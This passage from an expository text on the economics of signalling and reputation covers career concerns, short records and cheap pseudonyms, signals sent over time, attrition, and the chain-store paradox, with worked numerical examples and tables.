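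How customers learn about quality also affects when a firm invests in it. In Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, quality depends on past investment and can change only at occasional random moments. If customers learn through breakthroughs that only a good product can achieve, a firm invests when its reputation is low and stops when it is high. If they learn through breakdowns that only a poor product suffers, a firm with a high reputation invests to protect it, but a firm that has had a breakdown may stop investing permanently, since customers who expect no investment will not revise their low opinion.

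### Careers in which nobody knows the talent

In the models above, the sender knows her type. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, considered a manager who knows no more about her talent than employers do. She has no private information to signal, but she still has a reason to influence what employers learn. Her output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total and pay her in advance according to the output they expect.

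If a manager works harder, her output rises, which makes her look more talented and raises her later wages. In equilibrium, employers know how hard a manager in her position will work, and they subtract the effect of that effort from her output before judging her talent. Holmström concludes that "the manager cannot fool the market", but she must still work as hard as employers expect, because they would mistake lower output for a lack of talent.

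The manager's incentive to work hard weakens as her record grows. If employers are initially as uncertain about her talent as they are about one period's luck, her first result has a weight of 1/2 in the second period's wage, 1/3 in the third and 1/10 in the tenth. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an endless career, an extra unit of output in the first period is worth 1.56 in later wages. An extra unit in the tenth period is worth 0.53, and in the thirtieth 0.23. The efficient return is 1, since one unit of output is worth 1 to the employer. The manager therefore works too hard at the start of her career and too little later, and her effort approaches zero over time.

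Talent that changes over time preserves the incentive, as new owners do for firms. If talent shifts randomly each period and the variance of the shifts is half that of luck, employers eventually give the latest result a weight of 1/2, and the return to effort settles at 0.82. If the variance of the shifts is only 1% of that of luck, the return settles at 0.46. More luck in output weakens the reputational incentive because employers learn more slowly and the rewards come later. Only a manager who does not discount the future would settle at the efficient effort. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some of the mathematics but left these results qualitatively unchanged.

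If types never change, Holmström's manager exerts effort early in a career, but Mailath and Samuelson's firm never does. Wolitzky attributes the difference to whether type has value without effort. A talented manager produces more even when idle, so employers will pay for a reputation for talent after effort has stopped. A competent firm that exerts no effort is no better than an inept one, so its reputation is worth nothing once customers expect it to stop.

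Holmström's results do not depend entirely on the manager's ignorance of her talent. *Spence meets Holmström* (Heinsalu, 2015) analyses a sender who knows her type and signals repeatedly, as a student does through a series of exams. The student makes more effort when exam results depend less on luck, and less effort when employers already have a precise idea of her ability. She also makes less effort now if employers can sort people better later, because they will soon rely on the later results. It does not matter whether she sees her own results, provided employers do.

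The decline in effort depends on short-term pay. Prat and Jovanovic's *Dynamic contracts when the agent's quality is unknown* (2014) finds the reverse when employer and worker can sign a long-term contract. As the worker's quality becomes clear, she has less room to manipulate the employer's beliefs, so she becomes easier to motivate.

### Short, private and disposable records

How long a low-ability sender can pass as a better one depends on how many of her results each receiver sees. An expert who would lose a single client's confidence after ten jobs can do about 100 if she divides them equally among ten clients who don't share information. If each job is for a new client who can't see her past work, every relationship is one-shot and nobody exposes her, however long her career lasts.

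Forgetting has a similar effect. Suppose that the client in the main example judges the expert only by her latest results, starting from 80% each time. If the client remembers two jobs, his confidence in her never falls below 50%. If he remembers three, it falls below 50% only after three failures in a row, which takes 14 jobs on average for a low type and 84 for a high type. Short memory thus protects a low type, but a client with a three-job memory also eventually drops every high type, whereas one who remembers everything keeps most of them.

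A short record can also make a reputation cyclical. Mailath and Samuelson describe a simplified version of a model by Qingmin Liu in which each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous period. Some firms always work, and the rest are opportunists. An opportunist with a good record cheats the next customer, works until it has restored its record, then cheats again. Customers accept the risk if at least half of firms always work. If they could see the full record, they would soon identify the opportunist and never trust it again. But a full record also keeps reputations from lasting, because when types are fixed and results are noisy, customers who keep receiving informative results eventually learn the firm's type. In some models, a rating agency that publishes only a coarse current rating can therefore sustain good behaviour for longer than complete information would.

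Buyers who lack a seller's full record may instead watch what other buyers do. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, shows that this can fail badly, and that the seller's patience makes it worse. A patient seller will supply good quality even for a small chance of winning a buyer's trust, so in some equilibria that chance is small. Buyers' choices then reveal very little about quality, and later buyers who copy them learn slowly. Letting each buyer see the last 20 sales instead of the last ten does not rule out these equilibria. In markets like those Pei models, certifying a small sample of good products can rule them out, even if only current buyers see the certificates, but only if sellers cannot forge them or attach them to poor products. Warnings about poor products do not help on their own.

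Competition can also shorten the time a low-ability firm passes as a better one. *Competitive Equilibrium and Reputation Under Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Vial, 2008) describes a model by Johannes Hörner in which all firms charge the same price, so a customer leaves after a single bad experience. This keeps competent firms making an effort even if owners never change. In Vial's own model, everyone sees the same record, and a firm with a bad result can keep trading at a lower price. Because owners may change, individual reputations rise and fall indefinitely while their overall distribution stays constant.

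A record is also weaker evidence of ability if its owner can sell or discard it. In Mailath and Samuelson's model, where departing firms sell their names, competent entrants mostly buy average reputations and build them up. Inept entrants prefer either low reputations or high ones, which they then run down. Customers take time to lose confidence in a good name, so an inept firm that buys one gains time before it is exposed.

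Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied websites where users can create a new identity with a few keystrokes. In their model, randomly matched players play a prisoner's dilemma and can see the full history of each other's current names. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate by punishing only those who cheated last time. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, so welcoming newcomers encourages cheating.

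In the earlier example, a mimic who changes her name after being exposed can again earn whatever a newcomer earns. If newcomers start with 80% confidence, she can gain 40, change her name and do it again. Communities respond by making newcomers "pay their dues", accepting poor treatment until they have built up a record. Dues of more than 40 would make each new start unprofitable, while an honest expert would pay them only once.

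The dues harm honest newcomers, and Friedman and Resnick prove that this harm is largely unavoidable. Players could trust newcomers until anybody cheats and then punish everyone, but one malicious player or accidental move would destroy cooperation. In a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than distrusting newcomers does. Entry fees avoid the mistreatment but exclude people who gain little from taking part. Friedman and Resnick instead propose using encryption to give each person a single pseudonym for each community. Nobody could link the pseudonym to a real name, but its owner could not replace it, so a cheat would keep her record while remaining anonymous.

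## Signals that must be kept up over time

So far the sender has sent her whole signal at once, and time has mattered only through the results that followed. But many signals take time to send. A student attends school year after year, and a firm under investigation may hold its price down for as long as the regulator is watching. The receiver sees each part of the signal as it arrives and can respond before the next one.

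Signalling over several periods can help when one period's signal is too small to separate the types. In the worker example, a low type produces 1 and a high type produces 2, and a unit of education costs the low type 1 and the high type 1/2. Suppose schools can teach at most half a unit per period. One period is not enough to separate the types, as in the earlier example with a limit of 1/2. Two periods cost a low type 1, which cancels the raise from 1 to 2, but cost a high type only 0.5. If employers wait until the end and pay 2 only to workers who completed both periods, high types net 1.5, the same as in the least-cost separating equilibrium without a cap.

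### Why employers may not wait

If only high types enrol, employers know after the first period that every student is a high type. The second period adds nothing to output. A student who finishes it will earn 2 at a further cost of 0.25, so halfway through she would accept any wage above 1.75. An employer who offers her 1.9 at that point makes a profit of 0.1, and competition between employers pushes the offer up to 2.

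Once employers pay the high wage of 2 halfway through schooling, a low type can enrol for one period, leave with that wage and net 1.5 instead of 1. All low types then enrol, so employers can no longer learn anything from enrolment. Smaller instalments seem to make this worse, because a low type could earn the high wage for 0.1 if schools taught a tenth of a unit at a time.

Andrew Weiss pointed out this problem in 1983. Anat Admati and Motty Perry raised it again in 1987, in an article on delay in bargaining, and concluded that types cannot separate when signalling takes time and employers can make offers throughout. Paul Beaudry and Michel Poitevin made a similar point about contracts in 1993. If a contract reveals a party's type when she signs it, both sides may want to renegotiate its wasteful terms before carrying them out.

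Weiss avoided the problem by assuming that employers also value success in the final exam, so a student who has not yet taken it is worth less to them than a graduate. Adding noise also avoids the problem. In models by Francesc Dilmé (2017) and Sander Heinsalu (2018), the receiver sees the sender's actions imperfectly, so no single instalment is fully convincing and the receiver learns gradually. But neither change resolves the original question, about a signal that everyone sees clearly and that has no value in itself.

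### When a few low types stay in school

By the unravelling argument, low types cannot all stay out of school, because enrolling would then bring the high wage at once. They cannot all enrol either if the wage employers will pay them, minus the cost of schooling, is no more than they could earn without it. So some may enrol while others do not, which is what Noldeke and van Damme found when they turned the argument into a full game.

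In Noldeke and van Damme's game, two employers make public offers at regular intervals of length Δ. After each round, the worker either accepts an offer or stays in school until the next one, which costs a low type Δ and a high type Δ/2. Schooling has a maximum length, which here is long enough for the types to separate. As in the game with a single choice of education, many outcomes are possible in equilibrium. Noldeke and van Damme therefore require employers to attribute an unexpected rejection to a high type, who has more reason to stay in school because it costs her less.

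Suppose that half of workers are high types and Δ = 1/2. The equilibrium then runs as follows.

1. Both employers offer 1 at the start. Two thirds of low types accept, while all high types and the remaining third of low types go to school.
2. Three quarters of students are now high types, so their average output is 1.75.
3. Halfway through, employers offer a student 1.75 with probability 1/2. Otherwise they make offers that she will reject, and she gets 1.75 at the end.

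A low type who enrols spends 0.75 on average and nets 1, the same as she would get by taking the first offer. A high type nets 1.375.

Employers can wait because they are not quite sure that every student is a high type. At the halfway point, a high type will turn down any offer below 1.75, since another half-unit of school costs her 0.25 and lets her prove her type and earn 2 at the next round of offers. An employer who offers 1.75 attracts every student and only breaks even, while a lower offer would attract low types at best. If all students were certainly high types, employers would compete to hire them immediately, but the few low types among them make early hiring unprofitable.

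With prior belief p, the share of low types who start school is

r = p·Δ / (2·(1 − p)·(1 − Δ/2)),

as long as p is below 1 − Δ/2. The table shows what happens as offers become more frequent.

| Gap between offers (p = 1/2) | Low types who start school | Wage after school | Average time in school | High type's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33% | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.375 |
| 1/10 | 5.3% | 1.95 | 0.95 | 1.475 |
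| 1/100 | 0.5% | 1.995 | 0.995 | 1.4975 |
| Towards 0 | Towards 0 | Towards 2 | Towards 1 | Towards 1.5 |

Admati and Perry were therefore right that the types cannot separate fully as long as there is some gap between offers. But as the gap shrinks, fewer low types are in school and the outcome approaches least-cost separation, contrary to the intuition about small instalments.

Only the average time in school has to approach 1. In one equilibrium that Noldeke and van Damme construct, a high type leaves after 0.75 units with probability 2/3 and after 1.5 units with probability 1/3. This randomness comes from the assumption that each additional unit costs a high type the same. If each additional unit costs her more than the last, the leaving date becomes predictable in the limit.

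### What employers must see

This solution depends on employers seeing one another's offers. A high type turns down an early offer because the other employer will see her refusal and pay more for her next time. If the offer were private, the other employer wouldn't know she had refused it. Noldeke and van Damme left the case of private offers open. Jeroen Swinkels studied it in 1999, and *Only Time Will Tell* (Starkov, 2022) reports his result that pooling is then the only equilibrium. In practice, a student can show a rival employer a written offer, but the rival may not know whether it is genuine or whether she has already rejected others.

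Without the restriction on beliefs, public offers also let employers collude to pay too little. If one employer raises its offer, its rival will offer even more in the next round, so high types wait and the employer who broke the agreement hires only low types. If schooling can last long enough, this threat can support an equilibrium in which all workers accept a wage below 1, less than even a low type produces.

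Strange beliefs can also separate the types completely. In one such equilibrium, low types accept slightly less than 1 at the start and high types accept exactly 1 one period later, though employers know that high types produce 2. A student who rejects this wage does not get a better one, because employers switch from being certain that she is a high type to being certain that she is a low type. The low wage for educated workers, rather than the cost of education, keeps low types out of school. Noldeke and van Damme regard such equilibria as unreasonable and rule them out with a restriction that also prevents employers from suspecting a low type again after ruling her out.

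If employers could bid only after a worker had left school for good, they could not hire her early, and a worker who left too soon would look like a low type. Noldeke and van Damme expect almost the same outcomes under this rule. Their result also requires some limit, however long, on the length of schooling. Without a final period, the restriction on beliefs no longer prevents collusion, even when employers know that the worker is a high type.

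### Rewards that also come in instalments

In the school example, the employer hires the worker once and cannot cut her wage later. Many signallers are instead paid repeatedly. A firm sells to customers every month, and they can leave if it stops doing what persuaded them. This gives the receiver another way to make the signaller keep signalling, provided that the receiver's belief can still change once it has settled.

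Kaya (2009), in *Repeated signaling games*, analyses a sender whose type never changes and whose past actions are all visible. A large class of signal sequences, including some complicated ones, can then separate a high type from a low type. To see why, suppose there are two periods with no discounting, and the receiver pays 2 per period to a sender he believes to be a high type and 1 to one he believes to be a low type. If the sender departs from the expected sequence, the receiver takes her for a low type from then on.

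Let x₁ and x₂ be what the signals in the two periods would cost a low type. She can copy a high type in the first period and then stop, or copy her in both. To deter her, the sequence must satisfy two conditions:

- x₁ ≥ 1, so that copying once does not pay.
- x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, so that copying twice does not pay.

Signals that cost 1 per period for a low type satisfy both conditions, as does a single signal at the start that costs her 2. Many sequences in between also satisfy them, as do many that cost more than necessary, as long as the high type still finds them worthwhile.

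The least-cost sequence depends on how the high type's costs compare with the low type's. The table gives the high type's total cost in three cases. In the first, any signal costs her half as much as it would cost a low type. In the second, a signal that costs a low type x costs her x²/4, so large signals cost her relatively more. In the third, the first unit of a low type's cost in any period corresponds to a cost of 0.5 for her and the next unit to only 0.25, so large signals cost her relatively less.

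| Low type's cost in each period | High type's total cost: always half | Large signals relatively expensive | Large signals relatively cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1.5, then 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 2, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The high type does best to spread her signals out over time when large signals are relatively costly for her, and to do all her signaling at the start when their relative cost is low. More generally, Kaya finds that the shape of the least-cost sequence depends on the relative curvature of the types' payoffs, which measures how much each type values a smooth payoff over time. Least-cost sequences usually have a simple structure.

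To find them, Kaya summarises the past in a single variable that can be interpreted as a measure of reputation. In the two-period example, this variable can be the amount by which a mimic's costs so far exceed her gains. If the first signal cost her 1.5 and brought her a raise of 1, her costs exceed her gains by 0.5, and the second signal needs to cost her only another 0.5. This measure differs from reputation in the sense of the receiver's belief, which reaches certainty after the first signal in all three sequences even though the remaining cost differs between them.

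The high type may therefore have to keep signaling after the receiver knows her type. An earlier version, Kaya's *Repeated Signaling Games* (2005), notes that many least-cost sequences have this feature. In the example, a high type who sends the first signal but skips the second earns 1 instead of 2 in the second period, because the receiver reverses his opinion of her.

If the receiver could not change his mind, the sender would stop after the first signal, and so would anyone who copied her. The first signal would then separate the types only if it cost a low type at least 2, or at least 10 with ten periods of pay still to come. Because the sender can lose the receiver's good opinion, she can spread the cost of signaling over time instead of bearing it all at the start.

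This solution fails if the cap on signals is too low. In the example, being taken for a high type brings a raise of 1 per period, so a low type would still profit from copying if signals could cost her at most 0.5 per period. If the raise were 0.25, the same cap would do no harm. To deter copying, the signals must have cost a low type at least as much as she has gained from them by every point in the relationship.

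### Types that can change

A receiver has good reason to ask for new evidence if the sender's type may have changed since the last signal. In *Repeated Signalling and Reputation*, Roddie (2008) models a sender whose type may change each period, though today's type still helps predict tomorrow's. If the sender takes a higher action today, the receiver expects a higher type tomorrow, and therefore better behaviour, and so treats the sender better.

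For example, suppose customers pay a shop in advance an amount equal to the level of service they expect. A careless owner's ideal level of service is 0, and a conscientious owner's is 1. Service that differs by d from the owner's ideal costs her d²/2. Each period, an owner of either type has a 10% chance of becoming the other type, and owners do not discount the future.

We can solve the example backwards. In the last period nobody has a reason to signal, so a careless owner provides service of 0 and a conscientious one provides 1. Customers who knew in the previous period that the owner was conscientious will pay 0.9, and those who knew that she was careless will pay 0.1. Appearing conscientious in the second-to-last period is therefore worth 0.8. To deter a careless owner from imitating her, a conscientious owner must provide a level of service a that satisfies a²/2 ≥ 0.8, which means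 at least about 1.26.

In the period before that, a good name is worth 0.8 × 1.26 = 1.01, because customers know that conscientious owners will provide 1.26 in the next period. The service needed to separate rises to 1.42, and we can work out earlier periods in the same way.

| Periods still to come | Careless owner's service | Conscientious owner's service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.26 |
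| 2 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.51 |
| Very many | 0 | 1.60 |

Roddie calls this the iterated Riley equilibrium because it applies the least-cost separating outcome again in each period. The sender's action depends only on her current type and the number of periods left. A longer horizon makes the high type's signal more costly here, but the types still separate. The sender also keeps exerting effort after a long record, as did the firms in the previous section whose owners might change, because earlier evidence goes out of date.

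Roddie selects this equilibrium by extending the D1 test to repeated games. The receiver interprets an unexpected action as a sign that the sender was overconfident about the response, and rules out any type who would have to be more overconfident than another to choose it. If two types pooled, a slightly higher action would persuade the receiver that the sender was at least the higher of the two. Her reward would jump for little extra sacrifice, so the two types would not keep pooling.

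The argument works only if the sender can take a slightly higher action. Roddie assumes that the highest possible action is too costly for any type to want, which excludes cases like the half-unit cap on education. The model also requires that types and actions can be ranked from low to high, and that the sender's gain from the receiver's response does not depend on her type or action.

### Separation and the value of commitment

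If the shop owner, whose ideal service is t, could commit to a level of service a and customers knew it, she would earn a − (a − t)²/2. She would do best with a = t + 1. Economists call this her Stackelberg action, and the resulting payoff her Stackelberg or commitment payoff. Ordinarily she cannot commit, and if customers had already paid for the period, she would prefer to provide only t.

Roddie shows that repeated signalling can replace such a commitment. When types rarely change and the end of the game is far off, an owner who provides a given level of service today shows that she is the type who prefers to provide it. Customers then expect nearly the same service tomorrow, so she effectively chooses their expectations when she chooses her level of service.

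The result has one qualification, which is that some owners must provide more service than they would like to commit to. If owners' ideals in the shop example range almost continuously from 0 to 2, a completely careless owner could gain from copying any positive service level a below 2, because a − a²/2 is positive there. Every other owner must therefore provide at least 2 to distinguish herself from the most careless. An owner whose ideal is 0.5 would like to commit to 1.5 but has to provide 2. An owner whose ideal is 1.5 provides her preferred commitment of 2.5. The most careless owner provides 0.

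Most theories of reputation, which the next section covers, reach commitment payoffs by assuming that the receiver suspects the sender may be a commitment type, which ordinary senders imitate. In Roddie's model, all types respond to incentives, and each tries to separate herself from lower types. The solution also works however patient the sender is, and the receiver's patience doesn't affect it. A sender who discounts the future puts less weight on the receiver's response, so with δ = 0.9 the preferred commitment in the example falls from t + 1 to t + 0.9.

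If the receiver cares about the sender's type as well as her actions, the sender has both a commitment motive and the signaling motive from Spence's original model, and the long-run outcome combines the two. Roddie developed this analysis in two 2012 papers, one on finite games and the other, *Signaling and Reputation in Repeated Games, II*, on the link with commitment payoffs.

### Signalling by attrition

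Suppose that types are fixed and that a receiver who has ruled out a type never considers it again. Starkov asks what a sender can still communicate if she acts very frequently and cannot commit to future actions. The receiver responds to his current belief, as a competitive market or a series of short-lived customers would, and a better reputation always helps the sender.

Under these conditions, high types cannot take an action that low types never take. If they did, the receiver would rule out low types as soon as he saw it, so a low type could copy it for one period and keep the high type's reputation permanently. As periods become shorter, the cost of copying for one period approaches zero, but the reward does not.

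Low types, however, can have an action that only they take, because no other type wants to copy it. The only informative pattern is therefore attrition, in which high types keep up a costly action while low types randomise between keeping it up and giving in. A low type who gives in reveals her type and does whatever suits her best from then on. The longer a sender persists, the more likely she is to be a high type, but the receiver never becomes certain.

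Starkov illustrates this with a firm whose prices a regulator watches. The example is motivated by a lawsuit that Epic Games brought against Apple, in which Apple argued in its defence that it had never raised its App Store commission. In the model, a firm under competitive pressure θ sells 1 − θa units at price a. Higher prices provoke more complaints, and the regulator is more likely to impose a fine if it believes the firm faces little competition. A firm facing strong competition is therefore the high type, and a low price is the signal.

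Let θ be 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let the expected fine be 0.6·a·(1 − E/3), where E is the regulator's current estimate of θ. A firm known to have θ = 1 would charge 0.30 and earn 0.09 per period. A firm with θ = 1 is therefore indifferent between charging 0.30 and keeping the low price only if the low price also earns it 0.09. As more of these firms charge 0.30, a low price becomes better evidence of competition and brings a smaller expected fine, so the low price must fall further to keep the remaining ones indifferent.

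| Firms with θ = 1 that have given in | Chance that a firm still charging the low price has θ = 1 | The low price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.135 |
| Half | 20% | 0.126 |
| 90% | 4.8% | 0.117 |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.115 |

Persistently low prices therefore suggest competition, but a single price cut does not. The theory does not determine how quickly firms give in, because the speed differs across equilibria. Everyone can also pool permanently, and in some settings, such as Swinkels's labour market with private offers, pooling is the only equilibrium.

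The firms with θ = 2 and θ = 3 charge the same price throughout, so the regulator can never tell them apart. With a finite number of types and a single-crossing condition on payoffs over the whole game, only the lowest type can ever separate, leaving aside information that does not affect any sender's payoff. A two-type model can therefore mislead, because its receiver learns almost everything in the end, whereas with three types he may learn only that the sender is not the lowest. If types form a continuum, full learning is possible again, because a range of the lowest types can give up the signal at each moment.

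Noldeke and van Damme's equilibrium also has the attrition pattern, but nearly all of it occurs at the start, when most low types take the first offer. With three types, their results differ from Starkov's. If a third type produces 3 and has an education cost of 1/3 per unit, Noldeke and van Damme find that the middle type leaves school after about one unit and the highest after about three, so all three separate in the limit. The difference arises because Starkov's receiver rewards a better reputation immediately, while Noldeke and van Damme's employers hold back the higher wage. To pass for the highest type, a middle type must stay in school for two more units, which costs her 1 and cancels the raise.

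### Can a receiver change a settled opinion?

Starkov's conclusion depends on receivers never reconsidering a type they have ruled out. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein called this assumption "never dissuaded once convinced" in their 1990 book *Bargaining and Markets*. Kaya's sequences and Roddie's equilibrium both achieve complete separation by violating it.

Starkov defends the assumption by arguing that the receiver still has whatever evidence led him to rule out a type, so later events should not make him reconsider it. Osborne and Rubinstein also appeal to consistency. When players know each other's types from the start, theorists do not let an odd move create doubt about them, so it seems arbitrary to allow such doubt when a player has become certain during the game.

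In Kaya's setting, a high type may keep spending on signals after the receiver knows her type. Both could gain by renegotiating so that she stops and they share the savings, just as an employer and a student could both gain from an early job offer. The receiver's threat to treat her as a low type if she stops prevents this, but to carry it out, the receiver would have to ignore what is already known about her.

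The receiver's certainty usually rests on an assumption about how low types behave. He has seen the sender do something he did not expect low types to do, which is weaker evidence than seeing her do something they could not do. An unexpected action may show that the assumption was wrong.

Suppose that half of senders are high types, that all high types send the first signal, and that one low type in 1,000 sends it by mistake. The receiver is then 99.9% sure that a sender who signals is a high type. If the low types who made this mistake always stop at the second signal, while one high type in 10,000 stops by accident, a sender who stops is a low type with probability 91%. If one high type in 100 stops by accident, the probability is only 9%. The receiver can therefore be rational to reverse their opinion, depending on which mistake is more common. This is consistent with the assumption, which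 does not restrict the receiver's beliefs here because they never completely rule out either type.

The assumption can also leave a game with no equilibrium, a criticism Starkov acknowledges. The attrition result therefore describes what informative equilibria must look like if they exist, but their existence has to be checked separately.

The assumption is most convincing when the type is permanent and a low type could not have produced the evidence. It is harder to defend when types change, as Starkov accepts in discussing Roddie's approach. In the pricing example, a firm's competitive pressure can fall when a rival leaves the market. A regulator once convinced that the firm faced strong competition would then have good reason to reconsider after a price rise.

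## How a long future makes weak types imitate strong ones

Roddie's shop owners keep separating because a conscientious owner can always provide slightly better service than a careless one is willing to copy. When the strong type has no stronger action available, a longer future can lead the weak type to imitate the strong one. The standard example is a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors and must decide whether to start a price war each time one enters.

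### The chain-store paradox

An incumbent has shops in several towns. In each town in turn, a different firm decides whether to open a rival shop, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. If the firm stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2 in that town. If it enters, the incumbent can either share the market, which earns the entrant 1/2 and the incumbent 0, or fight, which costs the entrant 1/2 and the incumbent 1. An entrant therefore stays out if it expects a fight with probability above 1/2.

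In 1978 the game theorist Reinhard Selten pointed out that fighting the first few entrants to scare off the rest fails if everyone knows the payoffs. In the last town the incumbent has nobody left to scare, so it shares the market, and the last firm enters whatever happened before. A fight in the second-last town therefore cannot deter the last firm, so the incumbent shares there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Fighting early still seems sensible, and Selten called this conflict between logic and intuition the chain-store paradox.

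Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the chain-store paradox by making the entrants slightly unsure of the incumbent's type. The incumbent may be tough, meaning that it would rather fight than share the market, and only the incumbent knows whether it is. In signalling terms, the incumbent is the sender, the entrants are the receivers, and fighting is a signal that is costly only for the weak type.

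Suppose entrants initially believe the incumbent is tough with probability 0.1. With a single entrant, the types separate, because a weak incumbent shares the market and a tough one fights. The entrant therefore expects a fight with probability 0.1 and enters.

### Solving the game from the end

With more entrants to come, a weak incumbent may fight to protect its later profits. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 1/2. Because a tough incumbent always fights, entrants who see a fight use Bayes' rule to divide their belief that the incumbent is tough by the chance they gave to a fight. A fight after an entrant chooses to come in therefore at least doubles that belief. The last entrant stays out if the belief is above 1/2, and the threshold halves for each earlier entrant, to 1/4 for the second-last, 1/8 for the third-last and 1/16 for the fourth-last. With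 a prior of 0.1, entrants stay out while four or more remain, and the third-last comes in.

The table follows an incumbent that fights every entrant it meets. Its first two rows describe what would happen if a firm entered unexpectedly.

| Entrants left | Belief that the incumbent is tough | Chance that a weak incumbent fights | Overall chance of a fight | Entrant's choice | Belief after a fight |
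|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | 100% | Stays out | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 78% | 80% | Stays out | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 40% | Enters | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% | Indifferent | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | Indifferent | 100% |

While five or more entrants remain, both types would fight, so they pool. With three left, a weak incumbent fights with probability 1/3. If it shares, it reveals that it is weak, and every later firm enters. If it fights, the belief that it is strong rises to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, which makes the next entrant indifferent. In the last town the types separate, as in the one-shot game.

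As in the earlier hiring example, each side's probabilities keep the other side indifferent. A weak incumbent loses 1 by fighting. An undisturbed town is worth 2 to it, and indifferent entrants stay out half the time, so its expected return is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the loss. If an undisturbed town were worth 4, entrants would stay out only a quarter of the time, and the weak incumbent would fight as often as before.

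The incumbent's reputation stays the same in the early towns because nobody enters, so nobody sees a fight. Entrants remain 90% sure that the incumbent is weak, but they stay out because they expect even a weak incumbent to fight. With ten towns, a weak incumbent earns 2 in each of the first seven and an expected 0 in the last three, for an expected total of 14. It would earn nothing if everyone knew it was weak.

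Even slight doubt about the incumbent's type is enough to deter entry. With a prior of one in a thousand, firms still stay out while ten or more towns remain, because halving the prior makes deterrence end only about one town sooner. Entrants that lose less from a fight are harder to deter. If they gained 0.9 when the incumbent shared the market and lost only 0.1 when it fought, a prior of 0.1 would keep them out only while 22 or more towns remained.

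The incumbent's patience matters as much as the number of towns. Kreps and Wilson show that the thresholds in this example stay the same if the incumbent's discount factor is above 1/2. If it is below 1/3, even an endless series of undisturbed towns would not make up for the loss from one fight. A weak incumbent then shares at the first entry, and the types separate however many towns remain.

This solution relies on a restriction on beliefs. Suppose two entrants remain and the incumbent is tough with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, the first entrant enters and both types of incumbent share the market, because the second entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson exclude such equilibria by requiring that a fight never make the incumbent look weaker. They also report Paul Milgrom's observation that a weak incumbent can still gain by fighting even if every entrant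 knows it is weak, provided each is unsure whether the others know.

### Limits on who will imitate

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion in a model with many kinds of incumbent and entrant. Predatory pricing, or cutting prices to hurt a rival, can be rational because a firm can recover the loss in other markets if the price cuts keep later rivals out. They were responding to a common argument in economics that predatory pricing is irrational because the predator loses money it cannot recover, which may be true when it faces only one rival.

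In their model, the cost of a fight differs between incumbents, and each incumbent alone knows its own cost. Entrants also allow for a small chance that the incumbent follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Economists call such a sender a commitment type because it plays one strategy whatever its incentives. Kreps and Wilson's tough incumbent acts on its incentives, but it plays the same role because it always fights in their solution.

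Because the cost of fighting varies across incumbents, none of them needs to randomise, as in Harsanyi's interpretation of mixed equilibria. Each incumbent fights if its cost is below a cutoff, which is higher when more markets remain. An incumbent that fights with five markets left would also fight with ten left, but not necessarily with two.

Even an endless future does not make every weak type imitate. Let an undisturbed market be worth 1 more to the incumbent than a shared one, and let q be the share of entrants whose alternatives are so poor that they enter even when a fight is certain. With very many markets to come, an incumbent fights if its cost per fight is below

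δ(1 − q) / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

With δ = 0.9, the limit is 9 if every entrant can be deterred. It falls to 2.6 if a fifth of entrants cannot be deterred, and to 0.8 if half cannot.

Entrants may also have a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, one firm can enter repeatedly, and the incumbent suspects that this entrant may be strong, meaning that it profits from entering even when the incumbent fights. A weak entrant can then imitate a strong one, just as a weak incumbent can. If both firms are weak, they may keep up a price war that loses them both money, each randomising between fighting another round and giving in, until one gives in and reveals that it is weak. Milgrom and Roberts think this closely resembles the price wars between Folger's and Maxwell House coffee in the eastern United States.

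### What a patient player can secure

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalised the argument in 1989. A long-lived sender meets a sequence of receivers who each play once and see all past actions. The receivers assign positive probability, however small, to the sender being a commitment type that always takes the action the sender would most like to commit to. A sufficiently patient sender then earns nearly its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

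The proof works by counting the receivers who can doubt the sender. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong 2026) illustrates this with a game. Each period, a firm chooses high or low effort while a consumer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. The consumer prefers the expensive product if high effort is more likely than not. High effort earns the firm 2 if the consumer buys the expensive product and 0 if he buys the cheap one. Low effort earns it 3 and 1 respectively. If they met only once, the firm would choose low effort and earn 1.

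Suppose consumers think there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to high effort. An ordinary firm can copy the committed type from the start. Any consumer who buys the cheap product must have thought high effort no more than 50% likely, so when later consumers see high effort, their belief in commitment at least doubles. Six doublings take that belief from 1% to above 50%, so at most six consumers can buy the cheap product. If they are the first six, the firm earns 0 from them and 2 from each later consumer, for a discounted average of 2δ⁶ per period. With δ = 0.9 this is 1.06, and with δ = 0.99 it is 1.88.

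More generally, if receivers respond well whenever they think the desired action has a probability above π, and the prior probability of the commitment type is μ, at most ln μ / ln π of them can respond badly. A smaller μ allows more bad responses, so the sender needs more patience. Receivers only need to expect the committed type's action, even if they doubt that the sender is committed.

In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended the result to actions that receivers see only through noisy results, which make reputation even more valuable. Suppose high effort satisfies a consumer 90% of the time and low effort 50%. A firm known to be ordinary can earn at most 1.75 on average, because it has a reason to work hard only if it loses customers after bad results. If consumers think the firm might be a commitment type, a very patient firm earns nearly 2.

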